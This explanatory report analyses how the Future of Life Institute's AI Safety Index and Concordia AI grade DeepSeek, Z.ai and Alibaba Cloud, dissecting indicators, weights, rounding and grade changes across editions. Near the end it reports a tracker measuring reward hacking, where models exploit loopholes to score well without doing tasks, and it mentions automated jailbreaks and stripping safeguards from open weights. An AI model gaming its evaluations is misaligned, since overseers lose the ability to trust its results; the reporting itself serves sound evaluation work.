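# Safety scorecards for Chinese frontier AI developers

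## The companies, the graders and the terms they use

An AI safety scorecard is an outside body's judgement of how well an AI company manages the risks its models create, especially severe ones such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These scorecards cover frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Two organisations regularly assess Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in the United States, publishes the AI Safety Index (the Index), which gives companies letter grades twice a year. Concordia AI, in Beijing, scores individual models for risk and describes what their developers do about safety.

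In July 2026 the reviewers for the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave an F to DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, and a D- to both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, also failed. The institute lists among the Index's limitations that it relies mainly on public information, cannot independently verify what companies claim, and finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek had also left the institute's questionnaire unanswered. Its F is therefore equally consistent with doing almost no safety work and with doing a fair amount but publishing hardly any of it. Grades could also be too high, because the institute has to take official company reports as truthful and would give too much credit to a developer that wrote well about badly run tests.

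### The three companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he had started with two university classmates. He still controls DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) put his stake in November 2026 at 67.4%, down from 81.65% in June, after a funding round of roughly 100 billion yuan. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* lists Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the telecoms carriers China Mobile and China Telecom among the new shareholders. While DeepSeek stays private, it does not have to publish an annual report. It is preparing for a stock market listing, which could come in 2027 and would require at least a prospectus.

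DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models, the V series and the reasoning model R1. The institute nearly dropped it from the Index. When the institute chose its companies in April 2026, partly from a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. The institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in advanced research. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off. If a later edition omits DeepSeek, the reason may be a capability ranking rather than safety.

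Z.ai, a Beijing company called Zhipu AI until 2025, develops the GLM models. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, then raised about $4 billion in July and another $5 billion in September, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026). Z.ai made GLM-5.2 open source in June (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*). Concordia described the September release of GLM-5.3 as staged, so graders should check which version outsiders could access, and when. Of the three Chinese companies in the Index, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire.

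Alibaba, by contrast, is a listed technology group for which AI models are one of several businesses. The Index grades its cloud division, Alibaba Cloud, and the relevant models are the Qwen family. In August 2026 the group planned to sell about $10.2 billion of shares in Hong Kong to pay for AI infrastructure, according to Kommersant's *Китайская Z.AI привлекла $5 млрд от продажи акций и конвертируемых облигаций* (2026). *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), found that in September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

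All three companies produce open models, as AFP noted in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, but some of their individual models may be closed. Licences also change between generations. Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024, then released Qwen3 in 2025 on terms that allow almost any use. Checking each model's availability and licence is safer than relying on its developer's reputation for openness.

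The three companies also differ in resources, but the Index's reviewers apply the same absolute standards whatever a company's size or country. Meinhardt and colleagues describe DeepSeek and Z.ai as short of computing power and therefore inclined to focus on a single flagship model, whereas Alibaba can use its own cloud and maintain many models at once. They wrote in December 2025, before the two smaller companies raised billions, so the gap may have narrowed.

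### The two graders

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014, according to 민 (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, a report in a South Korean daily. Its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. In a press release, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), the institute calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with a team of more than 35. It takes sides in public debate. Commenting on the July grades, Tegmark said that voluntary promises from AI companies do not make anyone safe enough. An issue of the institute's newsletter, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), covered New York's new AI safety law, a White House order on AI regulation and the results of a creative contest named "Keep the Future Human".

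The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to influence companies as well as measure their safety. Its two-page summary lists "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" as one of its purposes. There is nothing improper in this, and the institute is open about it. Two of the 37 indicators, the separate items of evidence that reviewers look at, directly reflect the institute's own concerns. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose credit for not answering the survey or for disagreeing about policy, regardless of how it handles its models.

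However, seven outside experts, who volunteer their time, decide the grades, using evidence that the institute's staff collect. The institute says it picked the experts for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. One of them, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so at least one panellist knows the Chinese setting first-hand. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether Zeng judged the Chinese companies differently from the other panellists.

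The survey is the institute's main formal contact with the companies, and the institute wants it to change their behavior. Tegmark said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions". The two-page summary describes the institute as an independent nonprofit and names no donors.

Judging by its publications, Concordia AI explains more than it campaigns. Its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, regularly covers Chinese regulation, company practice and the talks between Beijing and Washington. Concordia also produces a report on the state of AI safety in China, most recently in July 2026, and publishes its scores for models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It launched the platform's second version on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai,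 where it also ran a forum on frontier AI safety. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Concordia calls its evaluation of models independent. The front page of its newsletter names neither funders nor clients, so a reader who needs to rule out ties to the companies it scores may want to ask Concordia directly. Concordia is based in Beijing and convenes experts at China's biggest AI conference, which President Xi attended in 2026, so it may well hear more from Chinese developers than an American nonprofit does. It may also have more to lose by offending them.

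### Inputs, processes and outcomes

People speak of a company's "safety" as though it were one quantity. It helps to separate three things that a grade might be about.

Inputs are the money, staff time and computing power a company puts into safety. Together they make up its safety effort, whether or not it publishes anything about them. One example is the share of Z.ai's September fundraising that will go to safety research, which outsiders don't know. According to Business Standard's account of the stock exchange filing, about 60% of the net proceeds will go to research on next-generation models and a self-training system, 15% to expansion, and the rest to working capital and similar purposes. This breakdown has no separate item for safety research, which may or may not be included in the 60%.

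Processes are what the company does with its inputs, such as running tests, setting rules for itself, submitting to audits and letting outside experts probe a model before its release. Outcomes are how the models then behave and what harm occurs, for instance how often a model refuses dangerous requests on a standard benchmark.

Each of these is weak evidence for the others. A company can spend a large budget on poor tests, and good tests don't make a model safer if nobody acts on the results. A good outcome can also occur without any effort. For example, a model may prove harmless in a hacking test only because it is too weak to hack.

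Outsiders learn about processes mostly from documents, and three terms recur. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which risks it tests for, which results count as too dangerous, and what it does when a model reaches them. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model could help with severe harm. A model card, which some companies call a system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. For example, a framework might commit a company to holding back any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. Ideally, the evaluation then tests whether a new model can do this, and the model card reports the result, so that an outsider can check whether the company kept its own rule. Without a framework, the outsider has no such rule to compare the result with. The institute found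 no published framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and it says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

A model has open weights when its developer releases the parameters, fixed in training, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model outside the developer's control and alter it, including by training it further until its safeguards stop working. The developer cannot watch how people use those copies or recall them, so rules designed for models that run only on the company's servers, such as monitoring users for signs of misuse, cover only part of an open model's use. Mistral, the French developer that came last in the Index, told Axios that the Index penalises open models, and argued that customers can build in the safety controls their own setting requires. Openness also helps graders, who can test an open model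 as extensively as they like without asking its developer for access.

The Index is a company scorecard. Its reviewers assess developers' documents and conduct in six domains, or subject areas, using only material available by the evidence date, which was 3 June 2026 for the July edition. Concordia's risk index is a model test, which scores what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A model test can reveal a dangerous model even if its developer has published nothing, but it cannot show whether the developer knew of the danger or would have withheld the model if the result had been worse.

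Neither kind of assessment measures spending. The institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The two kinds overlap, since four of the Index's 37 indicators are scores from testing models on safety benchmarks, which a company cannot change by staying silent. For most of the other indicators, DeepSeek's F is based on what the company has published and what others have reported about it, so a test that DeepSeek ran and kept private looks the same as one it never ran.

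## How the Future of Life Institute turns documents into a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) explains how the institute selects companies and indicators, collects evidence and has it graded. The institute's home page lists no later edition, so the current grades follow these rules. Reviewers grade each domain separately and don't give companies an overall grade. The institute averages the reviewers' grades into a number, then converts that number into a letter. DeepSeek's average was 0.47, which converts to an F.

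### Choosing the companies

The institute looks for companies that have released the most capable models available, or that did so earlier and still invest in new ones. It wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and tries to keep those that qualified for the previous edition. Staff consulted the Arena leaderboard from 11 April 2026 to judge capability. They chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

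The institute kept DeepSeek for its research investment, although the company had no model in the top ten. This leaves the series of grades unbroken and prevents a company from escaping scrutiny by slipping a few places in a popularity vote. But inclusion may become partly a matter of discretion, and the facts can change between selection and grading. For example, the reviewers assessed V4, which came out after the selection.

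A grade can also draw on evidence about more than one model. For Z.ai, the evidence on dangerous-capability evaluations is about GLM-5, while the benchmark scores are for GLM 5.1. For Alibaba, the corresponding models are Qwen 3.5 Max and a preview version of Qwen 3.6 Max. Comparing an Index grade with a test of a particular model therefore requires checking which version each indicator used.

### The indicators and what each one counts for

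The institute carried over 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of their models. Keeping most indicators the same makes editions easier to compare. Because the 37 indicators are spread over six domains, a company can't earn a good overall grade by excelling at one thing, such as publishing research.

The domains contain different numbers of indicators but count equally towards the overall score, so an indicator in a domain with few indicators tends to count more than one in a domain with many. The table shows how much each indicator would count if a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, though reviewers don't have to.

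| Domain | Indicators | Share of overall score per indicator | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% | Safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | How a company's published rules identify, analyse, treat and govern risk |
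| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% | Plans for controlling very capable AI, internal monitoring, safety research |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 4.2% | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% | Published specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reports, lobbying |

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. With equal weights, those three would make up 12.5% of a company's overall score, while the four sets of benchmark results, which show how models behave, would make up about 7%. Someone designing the Index from scratch would probably not choose those proportions, which result from grouping the indicators by subject and weighting each subject equally.

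The institute treats Existential Safety as a separate domain because it considers planning for extreme risks urgent, although it acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. A few indicators in other domains cover participation in Western-led schemes, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which matters when comparing Chinese with American companies.

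### What the reviewers receive

The institute's staff collect the evidence and arrange it in grading sheets, with a column for each company. They prefer companies' own documents to secondary reports, but they also use journalism, especially for practices that companies haven't disclosed. Specialist groups supply some of the material. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, provided the indicators for that domain and shared its underlying evidence, but did not take part in the scoring.

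For biological and chemical risk, Anthropic's entry on the sheet condenses eleven pages of a system card into a decision, the reasons for it, a list of five types of test and notes on how the company ran them. DeepSeek's entry reads "Not Mentioned". This format lets busy reviewers compare nine companies side by side, but it also makes them depend heavily on what the staff found and chose to include. If the staff missed a relevant paper in Chinese, for example, every reviewer would probably miss it too.

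Each domain's sheet also summarises the relevant Chinese regulation for reviewers who may not know it. Where applicable, the staff add the corresponding provisions of the EU code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute sets no grading thresholds based on this material, so reviewers can use it as they see fit.

The institute publishes the sheets, which makes errors in them easier to catch. One sheet gives results from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark made up of five tests. It lists an average of 0.87 for Google's model, but that figure leaves out the model's score of 0.00 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The average of all five results is 0.70. DeepSeek's listed average of 0.80 includes its 0.49 on BBQ and would be just under 0.89 without it. There may be a good reason for leaving out Google's zero, since BBQ counts only exact matches and a badly formatted answer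 could fail. Still, the two averages cover different sets of tests, and outsiders can't tell whether this affected anyone's grade.

Staff also emailed the companies a survey on 20 April, about six weeks before the evidence date. The institute says the survey had 35 questions, but the section headings in the report's table of contents add up to 34: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before a model's release, three on the use of models inside the company, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. In this edition the institute also asked about outside evaluators' ties to the company, including financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. Without such questions, a company could describe a test as external even if the tester relied on the company for business.

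Companies can use the survey to disclose policies they have never published. For example, neither Meta nor Google DeepMind has published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers could draw on survey answers or related documents such as a harassment policy. However, the institute cannot verify the answers, and companies do not have to respond.

Not responding to the survey has only a small direct effect on a company's score. The survey indicator is one of ten in Information Sharing, so with equal weights, going from an F to an A on it would raise the overall score by about 0.07. DeepSeek was 0.23 short of a D-, so that indicator alone can't explain its F, although answering the survey could have raised its grades in other domains.

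### Seven reviewers and no fixed weights

The seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June, the day the institute stopped collecting evidence. Each reviewer graded only the domains closest to their expertise. The institute's description of its method does not include the number of reviewers per domain, which matters for the arithmetic below.

The institute gives reviewers a description of each letter grade to keep their grading consistent. In Risk Assessment, a C stands for partial assessments with little outside input and serious harms mostly controlled. An F stands for "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." These descriptions combine how well a company tests with how well it controls harm, though a company can do well on one and badly on the other. If a developer publishes no tests, a reviewer can see that there is no credible public assessment but can't tell from that whether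 serious harm is uncontrolled, and the scale has no letter for "unknown".

Within a domain, expert reviewers decide how much each indicator should count. The main advantage is that they can judge quality, whereas a checklist might award the same point to every company that had signed a safety commitment. In the Safety Frameworks domain, companies without a framework got some credit for signing, but one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Reviewers can also mark down a long framework whose thresholds are too vague to trigger any action.

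Outsiders can't reproduce the grades because they have the evidence but not the individual reviewers' grades or the weights behind them. If another panel read the same sheets and gave Z.ai a C, nobody could tell whether the panels disagreed about the facts, the importance of the indicators or the meaning of a C. The institute acknowledges a tension between giving experts this discretion and keeping grades consistent. Confidentiality may make reviewers more candid, particularly about companies they deal with professionally, but the institute could still publish anonymous grades, or at least the number of reviewers and the spread of grades in each domain.

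Other scorecards set grades differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) places them in a shared tradition of scoring companies, though they find indicators and set scores in different ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each criterion from 0 to 100%, with a fixed method and published reasons, so that others can check and repeat the ratings. This approach is easier to audit, but it covers only safety frameworks, so it would have little to score at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which have not published one. The Index can still distinguish between these companies because its reviewers also consider benchmarks, research and conduct.

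The panel's outlook can also affect the grades. Axios noted that several members share significant concerns about advanced AI. If all the reviewers are strict, every company's score falls, but the ranking may hardly change. Strictness matters more for the letter grades, which are supposed to reflect absolute standards. The Index is therefore probably more reliable for ranking companies than for judging whether the best of them deserves a C+ or a B.

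### From grades to scores, and from scores to letters

The institute converts grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale. At the lower end, C+ is worth 2.3, C 2.0, C- 1.7, D+ 1.3, D 1.0, D- 0.7 and F 0. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

The institute then converts the overall score back into a letter. The published results suggest that a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. A D- is worth 0.7 and a D is worth 1.0, so Z.ai's 0.88 earns a D- and xAI's 0.65 earns an F. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Z.ai a D and xAI a D-. The eight scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) fit the same rule, including Alibaba's 0.98, which earned a D-.

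Anyone repeating these calculations should use the report's scale. The web version, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), describes a coarser scale of A, B, C, D and F, worth 4 to 0 points. Under the same rule, Z.ai and Alibaba would get an F on that scale instead of a D-.

The report gives each domain a letter but no number, and these letters also appear to be rounded down. For all nine companies, the average of the six domain letters, converted to numbers, is lower than the published overall score. Rounding to the nearest letter would probably have made the average too high for some companies and too low for others.

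This makes it possible to estimate the scores behind DeepSeek's failing grades. Its overall score of 0.47 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2.82. It received a D- in Current Harms and in Information Sharing, so each of those scores was at least 0.7 and below 1.0. Together they account for between 1.4 and 2.0 points, which leaves between 0.82 and 1.42 for the four domains it failed, an average of about 0.2 to 0.35 per domain. The table gives the same calculation for Z.ai and Alibaba.

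| Company | Published overall score | Average of its printed domain letters | Domains with an F | Likely average score in those domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 3 | 0.33 to 0.63 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 2 | 0 to 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.2 to 0.35 |

A company can therefore get an F in a domain even if some reviewers gave it a passing grade. The lowest grade above F is worth 0.7, so an average of 0.2 means at least one reviewer gave a D- or higher. If DeepSeek's passing grades in those four domains were all D-, they made up between three-tenths and half of the total, and less if some were higher. Reviewers' comments on governance suggest how their grades could have differed. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

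The table also shows that domain letters alone can rank companies in the wrong order. Alibaba has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in governance (D- against F), yet its overall score is slightly lower. Z.ai must have scored higher in at least one of the domains where their letters match.

The overall letter grades also hide differences, especially at the bottom of the scale. Every score below 0.7 is an F, while the nearby grades each span only 0.3 or 0.4 points. xAI's 0.65 is closer to Alibaba's 0.87 than to Mistral's 0.33, but xAI and Mistral both get an F.

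The report gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 two different letter grades, a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The C is consistent with the grading rule, which requires 2.3 for a C+, and the table also marks OpenAI as having fallen from a C+ in the previous edition. The C+ in the text is probably a mistake. Rounding to the nearest letter would produce it, but would also raise Anthropic's 2.66 to a B-, and the text gives Anthropic a C+. An AFP story carried by NDTV also swapped two companies' ranks, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. It is safer to check the score in the table before quoting a letter or a rank.

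### How much a small gap means

The overall scores have two decimal places, but the grades behind them are coarse. Suppose five reviewers grade a domain (the actual number isn't public). If one of them raises a company's grade by a step of 0.3, such as from a D to a D+, the domain score rises by 0.3 ÷ 5, or 0.06. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so it rises by 0.06 ÷ 6, or 0.01.

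If one of five reviewers had graded one domain a single 0.3-point step differently, the overall score would have changed by about 0.01, which could have closed the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. The same change would be worth about 0.017 with three reviewers and about 0.007 with seven. Some steps on the scale are larger, such as the 0.7 points between an F and a D-, and one reviewer in five making that change would add about 0.023 to the overall score. The gap is too small to support any conclusion from Z.ai ranking fifth and Alibaba sixth.

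DeepSeek's overall F would take much more to change. Again assuming five reviewers per domain, each company receives 30 grades. Ten of DeepSeek's would have to rise from F to D- for it to reach a D- overall, while xAI would need only three of its Fs to become D-. For Z.ai to fail, eight of its grades would have to fall from D- to F.

These counts treat reviewers' judgements as independent, but they are only partly so because everyone reads the same sheets. If the staff missed a document that would have persuaded every reviewer in a domain to raise DeepSeek's score by 0.3, including it would have raised the company's overall score by 0.05, however many reviewers there were. One such document wouldn't have changed DeepSeek's letter grade, but several across different domains might have, particularly if they had persuaded reviewers to replace Fs with passing grades.

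The choice of domains can shift scores by more than a single reviewer can. Without the Existential Safety domain, Anthropic's overall score would be between about 2.85 and 2.93, a B- instead of a C+. Z.ai's would be between 0.92 and 1.06, either a D- or a D. DeepSeek would score at most 0.56 and still fail.

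## How to read a change in grade between editions

DeepSeek's overall score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 in three editions whose evidence dates span less than a year. The institute changed its indicators and its panel between editions, and its reviewers grade whichever model is the flagship at the time. Any of these can change a score even if the company does nothing differently, although a company's handling of severe risks could in principle also improve that much and then get worse again.

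The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in December 2024, and that edition did not cover DeepSeek or Alibaba. The institute added DeepSeek in Summer 2025 and Alibaba one edition later.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu in Summer 2025) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not included | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
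| Evidence date | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The other companies' scores give a rough idea of how much of each change was general. Between Summer and Winter 2025, Zhipu gained 0.50 points and DeepSeek 0.65, while the five Western companies gained an average of 0.11, so whatever raised the two Chinese developers' scores had much less effect on the rest. In the following edition, Meta gained points and the other seven companies lost them. DeepSeek lost 0.55, xAI 0.52, Z.ai 0.24 and Alibaba 0.11, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each lost 0.07 or less.

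### What changed besides the companies

The total number of indicators rose by only two in Winter 2025, but the institute added four, dropped two and moved one to another domain. Information Sharing grew from six indicators to ten. Three of the four it gained are new and record whether a company signed the EU's code of practice, the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the statement on superintelligence. The fourth, on lobbying, moved from Governance & Accountability.

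In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged Zhipu to publish the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. Once signing the Seoul commitments became a separate indicator, Zhipu could earn some credit for having signed, even though it had not published the framework.

Both indicators that the institute dropped tested how well models resist attack. One came from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, and the other from Cisco, which measured how easily automated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards) succeeded. DeepSeek was weak at resisting attack, and the institute had advised it to "address extreme jailbreak vulnerability before next release". In Winter 2025 the institute used a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety instead, and DeepSeek's grade in Current Harms rose from a D to a D+. The grade may have risen because the tests changed,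 even if the model became no more robust.

The panel changed too. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in Winter 2025. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left before the Summer 2026 edition, and Robert Trager joined. Zeng, who works in Beijing, was on the panel both when the Chinese scores rose and when they fell, which is a reason to doubt that his arrival explains the rise.

A reviewer leaving the panel can affect a company's grade as much as a new one joining. Suppose four reviewers grade a company in one domain and give it a C, two Ds and an F. The average is 1.0, a D. If the reviewer who gave the C leaves, the other three average 0.67, an F, even though their own grades haven't changed.

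Survey participation explains little about the Chinese companies' recent falls, because Z.ai answered the survey in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, while DeepSeek and Alibaba answered neither time. The survey's contribution to Z.ai's earlier rise is less clear. Cumming (2025) wrote in the institute's press release for the Winter edition that five companies took part "for the first time", but they can't all have been newcomers, because the institute had praised OpenAI's survey answers in the previous edition.

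The briefing on Chinese regulation that reviewers receive probably first appeared in Winter 2025. The Future of Life Institute writes that the Summer 2026 edition "retains" the briefing but also calls it an "addition", which looks like wording left over from the edition that introduced it. One passage also still refers to DeepSeek's R1, although the reviewers were grading V4. In Summer 2025 the institute cautioned readers that self-governance and information-sharing are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. By Winter 2025, according to the institute, reviewers were commending Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

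That timing makes the briefing a plausible reason the two Chinese scores rose so much more than the others, particularly in Information Sharing, which covers incident reporting. The briefing can't explain the later fall by itself, since the reviewers still had it.

### DeepSeek's rise and fall by domain

The last column of the table shows how much each domain could have contributed to DeepSeek's 0.55-point loss in Summer 2026, assuming the institute rounded domain scores down in both editions.

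| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Effect of the latest change on the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | D | F | -0.05 to -0.22 |
| Current Harms | D | D+ | D- | -0.05 to -0.17 |
| Safety Frameworks | F | F | F | up to 0.12 either way |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | up to 0.12 either way |
| Governance & Accountability | D+ | D | F | -0.05 to -0.22 |
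| Information Sharing | F | C- | D- | -0.12 to -0.22 |

The Summer 2025 letter grades should be read with more caution. DeepSeek's D and D+ add up to 2.3 points, which averages to 0.38 over six domains, but its published score was 0.37. Either the institute rounded at least one letter up or it combined the domains differently.

DeepSeek's rise in Winter 2025 came mainly from Information Sharing and Risk Assessment, while its governance grade slipped. The Future of Life Institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had helped set standards for them. Both are relevant to Information Sharing, where one indicator covers whether a company's leaders discuss extreme risks in public, but they are much weaker evidence of how DeepSeek tests its models. In the same edition, the institute was still asking the company to publish system cards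 and "basic model evaluations". The D in Risk Assessment therefore seems generous, and the earlier F may have been more accurate.

Current Harms is the easiest to explain of the four grades that fell in Summer 2026. Both of that edition's new indicators, on incidents and military use, belong to this domain. The institute reported American allegations that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba support the Chinese military, and public denials from only Z.ai and Alibaba. Reviewers also had benchmark results for a newer model, and judged that DeepSeek and Mistral performed much worse than the other companies. But this domain accounts for at most 0.17 points of the drop, so at least about 0.38 points must have come from elsewhere.

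In Risk Assessment, the evidence sheet has "Not Mentioned" for V4 under every type of dangerous capability, which would justify an F. It is unclear why DeepSeek got a D six months earlier, when the institute was already asking for basic evaluations. The domain covers current flagship models, so a document about an older DeepSeek model may have stopped counting when V4 replaced that model.

The fall in DeepSeek's governance grade from a D to an F is harder to explain. The four indicators stayed the same, and in both editions the institute asked DeepSeek to publish a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers knew of no reported retaliation at the company. Its entry on legal structure in Summer 2026 reads, in full, "For-profit company". None of this suggests that DeepSeek's conduct got worse. A change in who graded the domain could have lowered the grade, as in the example of the departing reviewer,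 or the same reviewers may have become less willing to pass a company they knew so little about. The institute had also added American state laws to the sheets, including California's requirement for an anonymous internal reporting channel, which may have raised reviewers' expectations.

DeepSeek's grade for Information Sharing fell from a C- to a D-, and the institute's summary of the reviewers' comments gives no reason specific to the company. The list of company progress mentioned DeepSeek's outspoken staff in Winter 2025 but has nothing for the company in Summer 2026. Reviewers may have decided that old statements deserved less credit without new ones. Readers can test this by comparing DeepSeek's entries for the ten indicators in the two editions' grading sheets.

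Reviewers may have given Chinese companies credit for obeying domestic rules when they first read the briefing, then decided that compliance alone didn't deserve it, which would explain both the rise and the fall. The institute's language shifted in that direction. In Winter 2025 it listed Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as progress. In Summer 2026 it described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. These aren't quite the same thing, since a company can hand over control in an emergency and still have its own plan for avoiding one.

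All three Chinese companies also fell in the same three domains (Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing), but so did OpenAI and xAI. Generally stricter grading probably explains at least part of the fall, but nobody outside the institute can tell how much without the individual grades.

### Letters and totals can both mislead

OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the C+ boundary. If five reviewers grade each domain, lowering three of their 30 grades by one 0.3-point step would be enough to cause that drop. Alibaba's score fell more than three times as far, but its grade stayed at D-. DeepSeek could have lost its Winter 2025 D as easily as OpenAI lost its C+, since its score was only 0.02 above the boundary.

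OpenAI's total barely changed, even though five of its six domain grades did. It fell in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing, and rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety. Five of Alibaba's grades also changed. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from a D, but its Current Harms grade rose from a D+ to a C- after reviewers found its benchmark results better than expected. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose from an F to a D-, partly because reviewers credited its dedicated safety teams. A buyer worried about how Qwen behaves would draw a different conclusion from these changes than a regulator worried about what Alibaba tests before a release.

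The score is more informative than the letter grade for comparing editions, and the domain grades are more informative than either. It also helps to check whether other companies' grades moved in the same direction and whether the institute names a document or event that could explain the change.

### How a grade ages

A grade starts to go out of date before the institute publishes it. The Winter 2025 edition came out on 2 December, 24 days after its evidence date, and the institute warned readers that it didn't reflect Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

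The Summer 2026 grades also predate newer models. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, successors to the GLM models that reviewers looked at, and Zvi's *AI #195* lists a newer Alibaba model, Qwen4 Max. If the new models are more capable, the old grades may understate the risk even if the companies are as careful as before.

A developer can lose credit it earned for an older model when a newer one replaces it. In Winter 2025, Z.ai got a D+ in Risk Assessment, and the institute praised it for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. In the next edition, Z.ai got an F. The grading sheet lists one test result for GLM-5 that looks relevant, a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. However, the institute's staff noted that Z.ai had reported the score as a measure of ability, not as part of a risk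 assessment.

Concordia describes the GLM-5.3 release in September as staged, which suggests that Z.ai may have become more cautious. The effect of the staged release on the next grade would depend on what happened between the stages. Testing by outsiders before the wider release would count under external pre-deployment testing in Risk Assessment. Published results for dangerous capabilities would count in the same domain. A delay with no testing might earn very little.

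Holding back the weights could help Z.ai in one domain by keeping its safeguards harder to remove, but it could also lose the company some credit in another. The Existential Safety sheet treats Z.ai's open releases as giving outside researchers "de facto deep access" to its models.

New test results can also change how an old grade looks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes a tracker that Gray Swan launched after the Summer 2026 edition. Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios for reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, while open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst. The article doesn't include Z.ai's rate or identify the GLM model tested, so readers can't tell from it whether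 Z.ai's models have become worse since June. The Index doesn't use the tracker, but the institute included a different Gray Swan test in Summer 2025 and could include one again.

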